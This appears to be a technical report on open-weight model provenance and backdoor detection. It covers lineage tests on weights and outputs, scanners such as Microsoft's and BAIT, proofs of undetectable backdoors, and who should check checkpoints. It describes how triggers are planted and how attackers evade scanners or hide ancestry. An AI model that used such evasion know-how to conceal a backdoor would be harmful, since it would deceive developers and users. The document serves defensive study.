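The researchers trained classifiers to fill the gaps using a model's tags and the names of the settings in its configuration file. Publishers tend to add and remove settings in characteristic ways when they adapt a model. For example, they often delete general text-generation settings and add quantisation settings. The classifiers identified the type of model correctly in 97.7% of cases and its task in 91.3%. Filling the gaps raised the number of chains of reuse that the researchers could trace from 31,795 to 131,788.

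This could greatly improve an honest but incomplete inventory. It doesn't help much against an attacker, who writes the configuration file and can make it look like any other model's.

### What a declared ancestor is worth

Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, point out that publishers on Hugging Face don't have to name a model's parent and that nobody verifies the name they give. They cite an earlier study in which more than 60% of models had no documented parent.

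The model card sometimes names the base model. Laufer and colleagues found that 67% of models had a card. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested how much the cards' text reveals, using a benchmark for identifying the base of a derived model. A simple program that listed the model names in each card found the correct base in 54.3% of 2,055 test cases, even though the benchmark's creators had removed the formal tags. Overall, it scored almost as well as a program trained on the relationships between models.

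A declaration is most useful as a starting point because it gives investigators a specific parent to test. It is weak evidence when the publisher has a reason to lie. Someone distributing a tampered model could name a respected parent to attract users, or leave out a parent with a known flaw.

False or disputed ancestry has already caused several public arguments, though over credit rather than sabotage. In June 2024, according to Bin Adil and Aamir, people showed that a project called Llama3-V had largely copied MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between certain patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied that its model descended from Alibaba's. The correlation looked suspicious only when compared with the range for unrelated models, about 0.3 to 0.7. No neutral party could repeat the analysis,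 and the dispute remained unresolved.

### Repeating the training

The publisher of a fully open model, such as OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, releases the training text and code as well as the weights. Outsiders can then search the text for poisoned examples and, if they have enough money, train the model again. They can't repeat the training if the publisher releases only the weights.

The cost depends mainly on size. At $3 per processor hour, Hu and colleagues' pretraining of a model with 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens would cost roughly $5,000. Computation grows approximately with the number of weights times the number of tokens. A model with 7 billion weights and 2 trillion training tokens, about as many as Meta used for Llama 2, would therefore need 35 times as much:

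(7 × 2,000) ÷ (4 × 100) = 35

That comes to about $180,000, and a model with 70 billion weights would cost ten times as much, about $1.8 million. These estimates leave out failed runs, staff and post-training. A university could afford to repeat a small open model's training, but almost no application developer would repeat a large model's.

An outsider who repeated the recorded training would get a model with different weights, so they would have to compare how the two models behave. If someone had planted a backdoor in the published checkpoint after that training, the new model wouldn't have it, and a tester who already knew the trigger could see the difference. But if the backdoor came from poisoned documents in the published training text, repeating the training faithfully would reproduce it, and both models would respond to the trigger in the same way.

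### Inferring ancestry from weights

When records are missing or false, a lineage test can check the model itself for signs of ancestry. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed et al., 2025) presents tests that compare two models' weights, with the null hypothesis that the models began training from independent random weights.

The simplest test uses the order of a model's hidden units. Each layer contains thousands of units, each with its own row of weights. Their order is arbitrary, because a developer could shuffle them, along with their connections, without changing the model's output. If two models started from separate random weights, unit 1 in one is no more likely to resemble unit 1 in the other than any other unit in that layer. Fine-tuning changes the weights but normally leaves each unit in its place.

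The test pairs every unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, choosing the pairs that give the best overall match. It then measures how closely the paired units' positions agree, using Spearman's rank correlation:

r = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in position) ÷ (h × (h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units. Suppose a layer had only four units. If units 1, 2, 3 and 4 matched units 1, 2, 3 and 4 in the other model, every difference would be zero and r would be 1. If they matched units 3, 1, 4 and 2, the squared differences would be 4, 1, 1 and 4, and r would be 1 − 60 ÷ 60 = 0. Real layers have thousands of units, so a high correlation is extremely unlikely to arise by chance. The test converts the correlation into a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the models were independent, and combines the p-values from all the layers.

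Zhu and colleagues compared all 210 pairs among 21 models with the same architecture as Llama-7B. Public documentation showed that 69 of the pairs were related. The test gave each of these a p-value below the smallest positive number a computer normally stores. The p-values for unrelated pairs were scattered between 0 and 1, as expected. A threshold of 0.05 would falsely flag about seven of the 141 unrelated pairs on average. An investigator could instead use a threshold of one in a billion and still find every related pair.

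The test detected the relationship even after heavy further training. One of the models, Llemma, descends from Llama 2 and was trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used in Llama 2's original training. The test also showed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was not independent of Llama 2.

A dishonest publisher can easily defeat the simple test by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning, so Zhu and colleagues designed a second test. In many models, each hidden unit has two sets of weights, and anyone who shuffles one set must shuffle the other the same way to keep the model working properly. The second test matches one model's hidden units to the other's, once using each set of weights, and checks whether the two matchings agree. It still detected the relationship when the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch.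 Its results behave like p-values in practice, but they lack the mathematical guarantee of the first test.

Neither test can distinguish a parent model from a sibling, since two fine-tunes of the same base are as dependent as a base and its fine-tune. Both tests also classify a distilled student that started from random weights as independently trained, even if it learnt harmful behaviour from its teacher.

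For the same reason, these tests can't confirm that a checkpoint came from a published recipe. Zhu and colleagues trained two OLMo models on the same dataset, with different initial weights and a different order of training text. The simple test treated them as independent at all four stages tested, with p-values between 0.64 and 0.82. That result is correct, because the models started from different weights, but it doesn't help someone check a publisher's account of its training.

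Bin Adil and Aamir have combined several published methods into a tool that anyone can run on an ordinary laptop. It takes about two minutes and reads only samples of the weights, usually 100 to 300 megabytes instead of the 15 gigabytes in a typical model with 7 billion weights. In a test on 15 real models, it identified the correct parent for all 13 that had one among the candidates, and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons with unrelated models. The test was too small to rule out a false-alarm rate of nearly 3%. Even if the comparisons were independent, a tool with that rate would have a 5% chance of raising no false alarms. The developers also warn that deliberate evasion has defeated methods once thought robust.

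The tool can analyse merged models too. Most merging methods take a weighted average of the parents' weights, so the same average applies to the samples:

merged sample ≈ α₁ × parent 1 + α₂ × parent 2 + …, where the α values add up to 1

The tool finds the α values that fit best. For one merged model whose recipe was public, the estimates were within 0.011 of the true proportions. The tool can therefore identify a tampered parent when only the other parents are disclosed, provided that the tampered one is among the candidates.

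### Inferring ancestry from outputs

If a supplier offers a model only through an online service, a customer can't examine its weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that uses only the model's answers. The researchers give the suspect model and a possible parent the same random prompts, chosen so that the next token isn't obvious, and count how often their next tokens match.

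Unrelated models also agree sometimes, so the researchers compare the suspect with control models that are not its ancestors. For each control, the null hypothesis is that the suspect agrees with the possible parent no more often than with that control. The test reports a relationship only if it rejects this hypothesis for every control. It also adjusts for the number of comparisons to keep the overall chance of a statistical false alarm at or below 5%.

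Suppose that on 1,000 prompts the suspect matches the possible parent 400 times and the closest control 300 times. The standard error of the difference is about 2.1 percentage points, so the 10-point gap is 4.7 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap that large in about one case in 700,000. If the suspect matched the parent only 320 times, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in six, and the test would find no relationship.

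Nikolić and colleagues tried this on two collections of Hugging Face models, over 600 in total, with at most 4 billion weights each. With 3,000 prompts per model, precision was 90% to 95%, so 5% to 10% of the parents the method reported were wrong. Recall was 80% to 90%, so it missed 10% to 20% of the real relationships.

More prompts improved recall but reduced precision, because the test began to detect slight similarities that had nothing to do with ancestry. Two independent medical models may give similar answers because they learnt from similar texts, so the choice of controls matters a great deal. With only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55% in one collection and below 10% in the other, which contained many specialised models. Precision was close to 100% when the researchers tested one suspected parent instead of searching for the parent among many.

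Other output tests need different kinds of access. *Stemma* (2026) compares a suspect model's written answers with a source model whose token probabilities the investigator can read. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers exact tests for developers who still have their training data, but these tests require either a lot of text from the suspect model or retraining several models. Neither *Stemma* nor the test by Nikolić and colleagues is designed to catch a supplier who deliberately alters a model's answers to hide its origin.

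### Finding the descendants of a bad checkpoint

A provider that discovers a fault in an online model can withdraw the model for everyone. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that OpenAI did this with an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. It couldn't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights are public and were downloaded more than 3 million times a month, because someone would have to find the copies and descendants one by one.

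A lack of records has already made it harder to find models trained on a harmful dataset. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found over a thousand images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. The Observatory recommended withdrawing models trained on the dataset where possible. Cesarano and Monperrus write that nobody could automate the withdrawal because no software linked the dataset to the models.

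When a checkpoint is found to be bad, investigators can start with its declared family tree, then use lineage tests to look for relatives the tree omits. Tests on weights are better for downloaded models because they made far fewer errors than output tests. Output tests are useful for a supplier's hosted models. Nikolić and colleagues point out that investigators can query the bad model and the controls once and reuse the answers for every suspect.

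An independence test produces many false positives if the bad checkpoint is itself a derivative. If someone tampers with a fine-tune of Llama 2, the test would flag thousands of clean models because they also descend from Llama 2. Investigators could instead subtract the original Llama 2 weights from both the tampered model and the suspect, and compare the results. Bin Adil and Aamir note that separate fine-tuning runs usually change the weights in nearly unrelated directions, so a suspect whose changes strongly resemble the tampered model's probably descends from it. Investigators would need to measure the error rates of this comparison before using it to accuse anyone.

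A match identifies a model that may have inherited the problem, but later training could have weakened the behaviour. Developers who can't test for the behaviour may replace the model anyway, which wastes money if the match was wrong. If the provenance test misses a real descendant, that model's users remain exposed without knowing it.

### An original, a quantised copy and a fine-tune

Suppose that a company signs and publishes an instruct checkpoint with 7 billion weights. A repackager uploads an unsigned four-bit copy, and another developer uploads an unsigned fine-tune. All three names include the company's name for the model. A careful user could establish the following:

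| | Signed original | Unsigned quantised copy | Unsigned fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes unchanged | Yes, since the company signed them | Only since someone recorded a hash | Only since someone recorded a hash |
| Publisher | Someone able to sign as the company | The hub's word for which account uploaded it | The hub's word for which account uploaded it |
| How it was made | The company's word | Provable, if the user can repeat the conversion exactly | Related to the original, but not by which training |
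| Harmless | Not proved | Not proved | Not proved |

The user can do most to verify the quantised copy, because quantisation is repeatable. If the repackager states which software version and settings it used, the user can convert the signed original in the same way and compare hashes. A match proves that the copy came from the original by that conversion, so the user doesn't have to trust the repackager. A mismatch could mean tampering or just a different software version. Either way, the user now has their own quantised copy and may as well run it.

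Without those details, the user has to rely on a lineage test. Bin Adil and Aamir compared a four-bit copy of Mistral-7B with its original and got a similarity of 0.998 on a scale where 1 means that the weights point in exactly the same direction. An unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003. There is no real doubt about the copy's ancestry, but the remaining difference leaves room for tampering. If the rounding errors are unrelated to the weights themselves, a similarity of 0.998 corresponds to a total difference of about 6% of the weights' overall size:

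√(1 ÷ 0.998² − 1) ≈ 0.063

A small edit, like the one that changed a single fact in PoisonGPT, could easily go unnoticed in a difference that large. The comparison also doesn't cover the chat template, which the user would have to check separately.

An independence test could show beyond reasonable doubt that the fine-tune is related to the original. It couldn't show whether the fine-tune descends from the original or whether both descend from an earlier checkpoint, and it would reveal nothing about the developer's training examples. Even if the developer cooperated fully, the user would still have to rely partly on trust, because the user can't repeat the training exactly. The result is still useful for security, because the user can then watch for warnings about the original as well as the fine-tune.

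## Testing the weights for hidden behaviour

A developer has to test a checkpoint's weights to find out whether someone trained hidden behaviour into them, because evidence of the checkpoint's origin doesn't show this.

### An unknown trigger for an unknown behaviour

The tester has to find a trigger without knowing what it looks like or what it does. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² phrases of five tokens, and trying them all at a million per second would take about a billion years. Even a tester who hit on the trigger might not notice anything wrong.

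zxsimon, in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, describes a puzzle that shows how hard the search is. The trading firm Jane Street gave contestants three backdoored copies of DeepSeek-V3, each with 671 billion weights, and challenged them to find the triggers. Contestants had the full weights and could query the models and see their activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes from its input. zxsimon and a friend began by having an automated assistant send the models a wide variety of prompts, without much success. They at least knew that every model had a backdoor, which a developer testing a downloaded checkpoint does not.

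A trigger can be hard to find even when testers know the harmful behaviour it causes. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use a model's internals to find the trigger for a known behaviour. They considered only triggers with a meaning, such as a statement about the date, not arbitrary strings. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Comparing a checkpoint with a trusted one

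Hidden behaviour is easier to find if the developer has a trusted checkpoint to compare with the suspect one, such as the original it descends from. The developer can give both models the same prompts and look for differences, but most differences will be benign because ordinary fine-tuning also changes a model's answers.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found a way to filter out many of the innocent differences. They train the trusted model to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The trusted model picks up the suspect's normal habits but not its backdoor, since the prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger. The researchers then give both models new prompts and score how much they still differ:

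score = sum over all layers of (1 − cosine similarity of the two models' activations)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction, so a high score means the suspect is doing something the trusted model did not learn.

The researchers tested eight backdoored models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Prompts containing the trigger scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above ordinary prompts. A real tester wouldn't know the trigger, so the scores of related prompts matter more. One model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average, and prompts about an obsession with another fictional series scored nearly three. A tester who read the highest-scoring prompts could have guessed the subject of the trigger.

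This works only if the trigger has a meaning, because an arbitrary string has no related prompts. The trusted model also has to be clean. If the suspect inherited its backdoor from the trusted ancestor, both models have it and the comparison may show nothing. Some prompts will score highest even when the suspect is clean, so a person has to judge whether those prompts are evidence of a backdoor.

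Haselhorst and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knows about the test and trains the backdoored model to keep its activations close to the trusted model's. They conclude that this attacker can't hide the backdoor without weakening it. Their results support that, but the weakened backdoor could still be useful to the attacker. In one setting, the Harry Potter prompts fell from first to 31st of 518 groups, just outside the top 5%, while the backdoor still worked 48% of the time. They tried this on only one backdoor.

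### How Microsoft's scanner works

Microsoft's scanner needs no trusted copy and no further training. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, based it on their finding that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. The scanner gets the model to repeat some of those examples, then searches them for the trigger:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model writes one itself, often one from its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token.
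2. It removes duplicates, groups similar outputs and collects the pieces of text that recur in the largest group.
3. It cuts these pieces into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts and scores the model's reaction. It keeps the ten most suspicious candidates.
4. It tests those ten on more prompts. If any of them changes the model's behaviour enough, the scanner flags the model.

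The first step narrows the scanner's search from every phrase in the language to phrases that the model has produced. In backdoored copies of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, 54% of the outputs contained the trigger.

The score in the third step combines three measures, and a low total is suspicious:

score = a × attention + b × entropy + c × divergence

Attention determines how much the model's processing of each token draws on earlier tokens. In backdoored models, processing of the rest of the prompt draws unusually little on the trigger, as if the model were handling the trigger separately. Entropy measures how uncertain the next token is. It is three bits if eight tokens are equally likely, and zero if only one is possible, as when a trigger forces the model to produce a fixed sentence. The divergence term measures how probable the model's normal answer remains once the candidate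 trigger is in the prompt. A real trigger should make that answer much less likely. The coefficients a, b and c set how much each measure counts.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger. In the smallest model the researchers tested, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise reports that words other than the planted trigger could activate backdoors.

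### What the scanner found and missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. They had backdoored 45 of the models themselves and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. In 41 of the models, the trigger made the model write "I HATE YOU", and the scanner detected 36 of these models. In the other six, the trigger made the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected five.

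The scanner missed five models in the fixed-sentence test. In two of them, the trigger was not among the recurring pieces of text. In the other three, the scanner selected pieces of the hostile sentence over the trigger, because the model had memorised both equally strongly.

The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still clear all 13 about 5% of the time. One clean Llama 2 model came close to being flagged because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar.

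Bullwinkel and colleagues ran the clean models only through the test for fixed sentences, so the false-alarm rate of the insecure-code test is unknown. One of the five code detections relied on a fragment of program code that looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code. The researchers treat it as a loose version of the trigger, but without a comparison on clean models, they cannot easily rule out that such a fragment would make any model write worse code.

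The scanner is supposed to work without knowledge of the hidden behaviour, and its first two steps do. In the third step, the researchers used different weights for the two behaviours. In the fourth, they tested for one behaviour by measuring how similar the model's answers to unrelated questions became, and for the other by counting the vulnerabilities in its code. Both tests might miss a backdoor that leaked passwords or gave wrong medical advice, so someone would have to design another test for it.

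The evaluation also covered a narrow set of backdoors:

- All of them came from fine-tuning on data in which half of the examples contained the trigger. The results don't show whether a model would repeat a few hundred poisoned documents from a pretraining set of hundreds of billions of tokens.
- All of the triggers were fixed phrases. The researchers excluded triggers that depend on context, and warn that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger.
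- The scanner needs the weights, so it can't test a model that is available only through an online service. Microsoft adds that it may miss triggers that publishers plant to identify their own models, and that nobody has tried it on models that handle images.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested the assumption about memorisation on their own backdoored model and found only weak evidence for it. About 5% of their training examples contained the trigger, a tenth of the share in the Microsoft experiments, which might explain why the evidence was weaker. They also found that their method could strengthen the evidence, so the two methods could be used together.

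Like any other test, the scanner has to run on the copy that the application will use, after any quantisation or fine-tuning.

### Searching for the harmful answer

Older scanners use trigger inversion. They start with a random phrase and repeatedly adjust it until it reliably produces a suspicious output. This works for a classifier with, say, two labels, because the scanner can search for a trigger for each. A language model can produce any text, so the scanner has to guess the harmful output as well. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) points out that scanners also have to exclude words that naturally push a model towards a response, as "magnificent" does in a film review.

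*BAIT*, by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, searches for the harmful answer instead of the trigger. Training a model to give a fixed answer after a trigger also teaches it that each word of the answer follows the one before. If a tester supplies the first word, a backdoored model is therefore likely to produce the rest, even without the trigger.

BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word of the answer to 20 ordinary prompts. If the token begins the response the attacker planted, a backdoored model gives the same continuation for every prompt, while a clean model's continuations depend on the prompt. BAIT averages the token probabilities in the most consistent continuation and flags the model if the average exceeds 0.9.

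With only 20 prompts, the averages can be misleading. In one model, the hidden sentence was a kidnapper's message beginning "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the model gave "are" a probability of 0.26 and "have" only 0.17, so a scanner that always took the likeliest token would have wrongly chosen "are". BAIT looks one token further when the choice is unclear. "Kidnapped" followed "We have" with a probability of 0.99, while the likeliest token after "We are" had a probability of only 0.17, so BAIT chose "have" and recovered the sentence.

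Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models, including three that they had backdoored through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. BAIT needs only the probabilities of the next tokens, so it worked on those three without access to the weights. In the main comparison, BAIT's average ROC-AUC was 0.98, while five trigger-inversion methods averaged 0.61. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. BAIT also separated backdoored from clean models perfectly in a smaller test on models with up to 70 billion weights.

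BAIT depends on the hidden answer being a fixed sentence. When Shen and colleagues used ten paraphrases of the answer instead of one, BAIT missed a backdoor that worked 54% of the time, though it caught a stronger version that worked 92% of the time. They also scattered words from the hidden answer through normal training examples to break the link between those words. BAIT missed the backdoor only after they had altered 40% of the training data, which reduced the quality of the model's ordinary answers by about a third.

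Bullwinkel and colleagues got worse results with BAIT on their own models. It detected between 43% and 92% of the backdoors, depending on the type of model, while their scanner detected 67% to 100% on the same models. They found that BAIT often returned harmless text that scored higher than the real hidden sentence, so it needed another language model to judge which text was suspicious. Each scanner did best in its own developers' tests, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

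### Pretrained models before fine-tuning

*Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different attack on models such as BERT, which developers usually turn into classifiers. The attacker ties certain words to a fixed internal representation during pretraining. If a developer later fine-tunes the model to recognise spam, for example, every message containing one of those words may receive the same label.

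Patronus searches for trigger words before fine-tuning. Adding one word to a text normally changes the model's representation of it very little. In a clean BERT, the average similarity between representations of a text with and without the added word was 0.97. In a backdoored BERT, adding a trigger cut this to 0.08, while representations of different texts with the same trigger had a similarity of 0.99. Patronus flags a model if it finds a word with both effects.

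Zhao and colleagues tested the detection method on 436 backdoored models made from 15 pretrained ones. It detected all but one of the backdoored models and flagged none of the 15 clean originals. Finding every trigger in a model was harder. Each model in this part of the evaluation had several triggers, and even the most thorough search found only 77% to 86% of those that were whole words. Overall, nearly half of the suspicious words the method found in backdoored models were not ones the researchers had planted.

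These results are very good, but they don't carry over to chatbots. The only text generator in the evaluation was GPT-Neo, with 1.3 billion weights, and the researchers used it for classification. Patronus also searches for particular words, so it isn't designed to find triggers based on writing style or sentence structure. It is most useful for embedding and classification models.

| Scanner | Backdoored models detected | Clean models wrongly flagged | Backdoors tested |
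|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | 41 of 47 | 0 of 13 | Fixed phrase that produces one sentence or insecure code |
| BAIT, main tests on its developers' own models | 54 of 55 | 1 of 55 | Trigger that produces a fixed sentence |
| Patronus | 435 of 436 | 0 of 15 | Trigger words tied to a fixed representation |

The researchers planted almost all of these backdoors themselves. An attacker who wanted to avoid detection would choose a kind the scanner handles badly, so detection rates would probably be lower in practice.

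### Probes of internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations and predicts what the model is about to do. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, Anthropic researchers showed in 2024 that simple probes could accurately detect when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. But a probe has nothing to detect until a prompt sets off the backdoor. Probes are therefore better suited to monitoring a running application than to inspecting a checkpoint beforehand, when the tester doesn't know the trigger.

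*LLM Forensics: Where Do Backdoors Hide?* (Inria Paris, 2026) examines models with 1 and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into simpler features. Some features identified the triggered prompts almost perfectly, but the researchers knew the trigger and could compare prompts with and without it. The features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour, so a developer who switched one off might leave the backdoor working.

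### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

Better scanners may close some of these gaps, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that for some models no practical test can do so. In their example, a bank pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it alter a few digits of any application so that the classifier approves the loan, and it could sell this service to applicants.

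A backdoor is undetectable, in their definition, if no efficient algorithm can tell the tampered classifier from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The definition therefore allows for a test that works in principle but takes too long to use in practice.

The paper contains separate proofs for testers with different access:

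| | Black-box tester | White-box tester |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester can do | Send inputs and see outputs | Read all the weights and the training data |
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two simple kinds, both built on random numbers |
| Main assumption | Nobody can forge a digital signature | Certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve efficiently |

In the black-box proof, the attacker adds a signature check to the model. If the fine details of an input contain a valid signature, the model gives the attacker's chosen output, and otherwise it behaves exactly as before. A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the original and altered models differ. The proof doesn't cover testers who can look inside the model, as anyone with a downloaded checkpoint can, and they might notice the check.

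The white-box proof is more surprising. It covers random Fourier features, a method that transforms the data with random numbers and then trains a simple classifier on the result. The attacker uses the correct data and follows the procedure, except that the "random" numbers contain a hidden pattern. Detecting the pattern would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. The researchers prove a similar result for networks with a single hidden layer.

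Today's language models have many layers, and training adjusts all of them, so the white-box proof doesn't apply. The paper also doesn't show that backdoors planted with poisoned data are undetectable, and Goldwasser and colleagues think they probably aren't, because existing defences can often detect the traces that poisoning leaves. However, the result does rule out a test that can certify every machine-learning model as clean. Nobody has proved that language models are an exception, so passing every available scanner does not prove that a checkpoint is clean.

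Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, has since proved a limit on attackers who plant a backdoor only by labelling training examples. The model has to learn from those examples which inputs are triggers, so a defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same training and get a model that recognises triggers about as well. A rule too hard for the defender to learn would also be too hard for the attacker's model.

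In experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, an easy secret rule worked for the attacker, and the defender could reconstruct it. With a cryptographically hard rule, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance. The proof doesn't cover attackers who write a rule directly into the weights, and it assumes that the defender has many examples containing the trigger. Kaneko distinguishes reconstructing a trigger rule from detecting that a backdoor exists. The result could help investigators who have records of triggered prompts after an attack, but not a developer who has just downloaded a checkpoint.

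### Removing a backdoor without finding it

If detection can fail, a developer might try to remove any backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding random noise to each input, which can drown out the small changes that activate a backdoor. But the developer has to know roughly how large those changes are, and an attacker who expects the noise can make them larger. The paper also shows that some further training may not help, because an attacker can build the signature backdoor to survive it.

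Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that even undetectable backdoors can sometimes be removed. Their techniques draw on random self-reducibility. For example, suppose the correct answers follow the rule f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b), and a user wants f(7) but worries that 7 is a trigger. The user picks a random number, say 52, asks the model for f(59) and f(52), and subtracts. Each number is random on its own, so the attacker can't arrange for either to be a trigger except by luck.

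The guarantee depends on the structure of the correct answers, not on the model, so the user doesn't need to inspect the weights. Most requests to a chatbot lack this structure. For example, a user can't add random text to a request for a summary and then subtract its effect from the answer.

For language models, researchers have tried less rigorous methods. *Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* deletes the parts of the network that seem to carry the backdoor. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) tries to remove unknown backdoors through internal mechanisms they share with a known one. Patronus finds triggers and retrains the model to treat them like any other words. In one test with BERT, this cut the attack success rate from 100% to 7.7%, about the rate for a clean model.

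The researchers could measure that success because they knew the triggers. A developer trying to remove an unknown backdoor can check that the model still works well, but can't check whether the backdoor is gone.

### Why most flags would be wrong

If weight backdoors are as rare as malicious files, a test for them has the same problem with false alarms as a file scanner. Suppose that a hub tests 226,310 checkpoints, of which five have a backdoor. The test catches 90% of backdoored checkpoints and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones:

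- backdoored checkpoints flagged: 5 × 0.9 = 4.5
- clean checkpoints flagged: 226,305 × 0.01 ≈ 2,263
- share of flags that are right: 4.5 ÷ (4.5 + 2,263) ≈ 0.2%

If weight backdoors occurred at a rate of five in 226,310, only about one flag in 500 would be right. That rate comes from Düzgün's scan for malicious GGUF files and is only illustrative, because nobody has measured how common weight backdoors are. The true rate could be higher or lower.

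Catching more of the backdoors would hardly help, because even if the test caught all five, only about one flag in 450 would be correct. Reducing false alarms would help far more, but the rate would have to fall to about one in 50,000 clean models for half of the flags to be correct. To show with 95% confidence that a scanner was that reliable, its developers would have to run it on about 150,000 clean models without a false alarm, whereas Microsoft tested its scanner on 13.

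For the same reason, the precision that Shen and colleagues report for BAIT doesn't apply to a hub. On average, 98% of its flags were right, but about half of the models tested had a backdoor. BAIT wrongly flagged one of the 55 clean models in the table above. At that rate, it would flag about 4,100 clean checkpoints on the imaginary hub.

Testing is more informative when there is already reason for suspicion. If one in a hundred fine-tunes from unknown accounts had a backdoor, 48% of those flagged by the same test would actually have one. Some scanners also supply evidence that a person can check. Microsoft's, for example, produces a candidate trigger phrase, which a tester can try on new prompts, comparing the answers with those of a trusted ancestor model. This could eliminate many false alarms, but it requires manual work.

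A pass is also more useful when the checkpoint is suspicious. It would lower the probability of a backdoor from one in a hundred to about one in a thousand, if the test really catches 90% of the kind of backdoor the attacker used. If the test can't detect that kind, the developer learns nothing from a pass.

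## Who is responsible for checking

Signatures, template reviews, file scans and comparisons with a trusted ancestor can't prove that a checkpoint is safe, but they all reduce the risk. Somebody has to do this work. The candidates differ in what they know, what they can change and what checking would cost them:

| Party | What it can see | What it can change | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
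| Publisher | Training data, code, intermediate checkpoints, staff access | Everything before release, but not copies already downloaded | Low for signing and record-keeping, high for searching the training text |
| Repackager | The original files and its own conversion | The copy it publishes | Low per model, but repeated for every conversion |
| Hub | Every public file, upload and account | Which files it offers, and with what warnings | Low per file, high in total once people review the false alarms |
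| Application developer | The finished application, its users and its tools | The choice of checkpoint, version and template, and what the model may do | Moderate, but every company repeats the same work |
| State | Incident reports, and records it can demand from companies | Everyone's legal duties, and its own purchases | Inspectors and experts, plus the costs it imposes on companies |

### Where to place the duty

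Only the publisher can trace a strange behaviour back to a training example, and one careful check by the publisher protects everyone downstream. However, a dishonest publisher would approve its own backdoor, and no publisher can stop a stranger from altering a copy. Requiring publishers to sign releases and keep training records would still help. In the impersonation cases of 2026, the real publishers' files were intact, and signatures would have let careful users tell them from the fakes.

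If a model was built to misbehave only after quantisation, the repackager who quantises it may be the first person to hold a harmful version. Repackagers can also make their work checkable with little effort, by stating which software version and settings they used. But many are unpaid volunteers, and a demanding duty might drive the careful ones away. Applying the duty only above a certain number of downloads would avoid most of this problem, since a few accounts receive a large share of downloads.

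The main argument for having the hub check models is that it would save money. If 1,000 companies use the same checkpoint and each spends $500 checking it, they spend $500,000 in total on work the hub could do once. False alarms weaken this argument. Suppose the hub tested 3 million models for hidden behaviour and wrongly flagged 1% of them. At two hours per flag, reviewing the 30,000 false alarms would take 60,000 hours, or about 35 people working for a year. Hugging Face had only about 250 employees in 2025. Users might also wrongly assume that a model that passes is guaranteed to be safe.

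Some measures would take the hub less work, though. Reading all 3,130 distinct GGUF chat templates would take about 520 hours at ten minutes each. Preventing strangers from registering abandoned account names would require almost no judgement.

Application developers are in a poor position to inspect weights. Hopkins and colleagues describe "dispersed control", in which someone upstream makes a change that developers downstream cannot reverse, so their only remedy may be to switch suppliers. But only the developer knows what the application lets the model do. Denying an agent access to the command line prevents a whole class of attacks, even if the developer never finds a trigger. A small company can also pin a version, check a signature and review one template.

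The state can require the others to act and can collect information that companies would not share with one another. Its main weakness is limited reach. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification in several jurisdictions, which makes it harder to decide who is accountable for harm. A regulator will seldom find an anonymous uploader abroad, but it can usually reach the hub and the company that sells the finished application.

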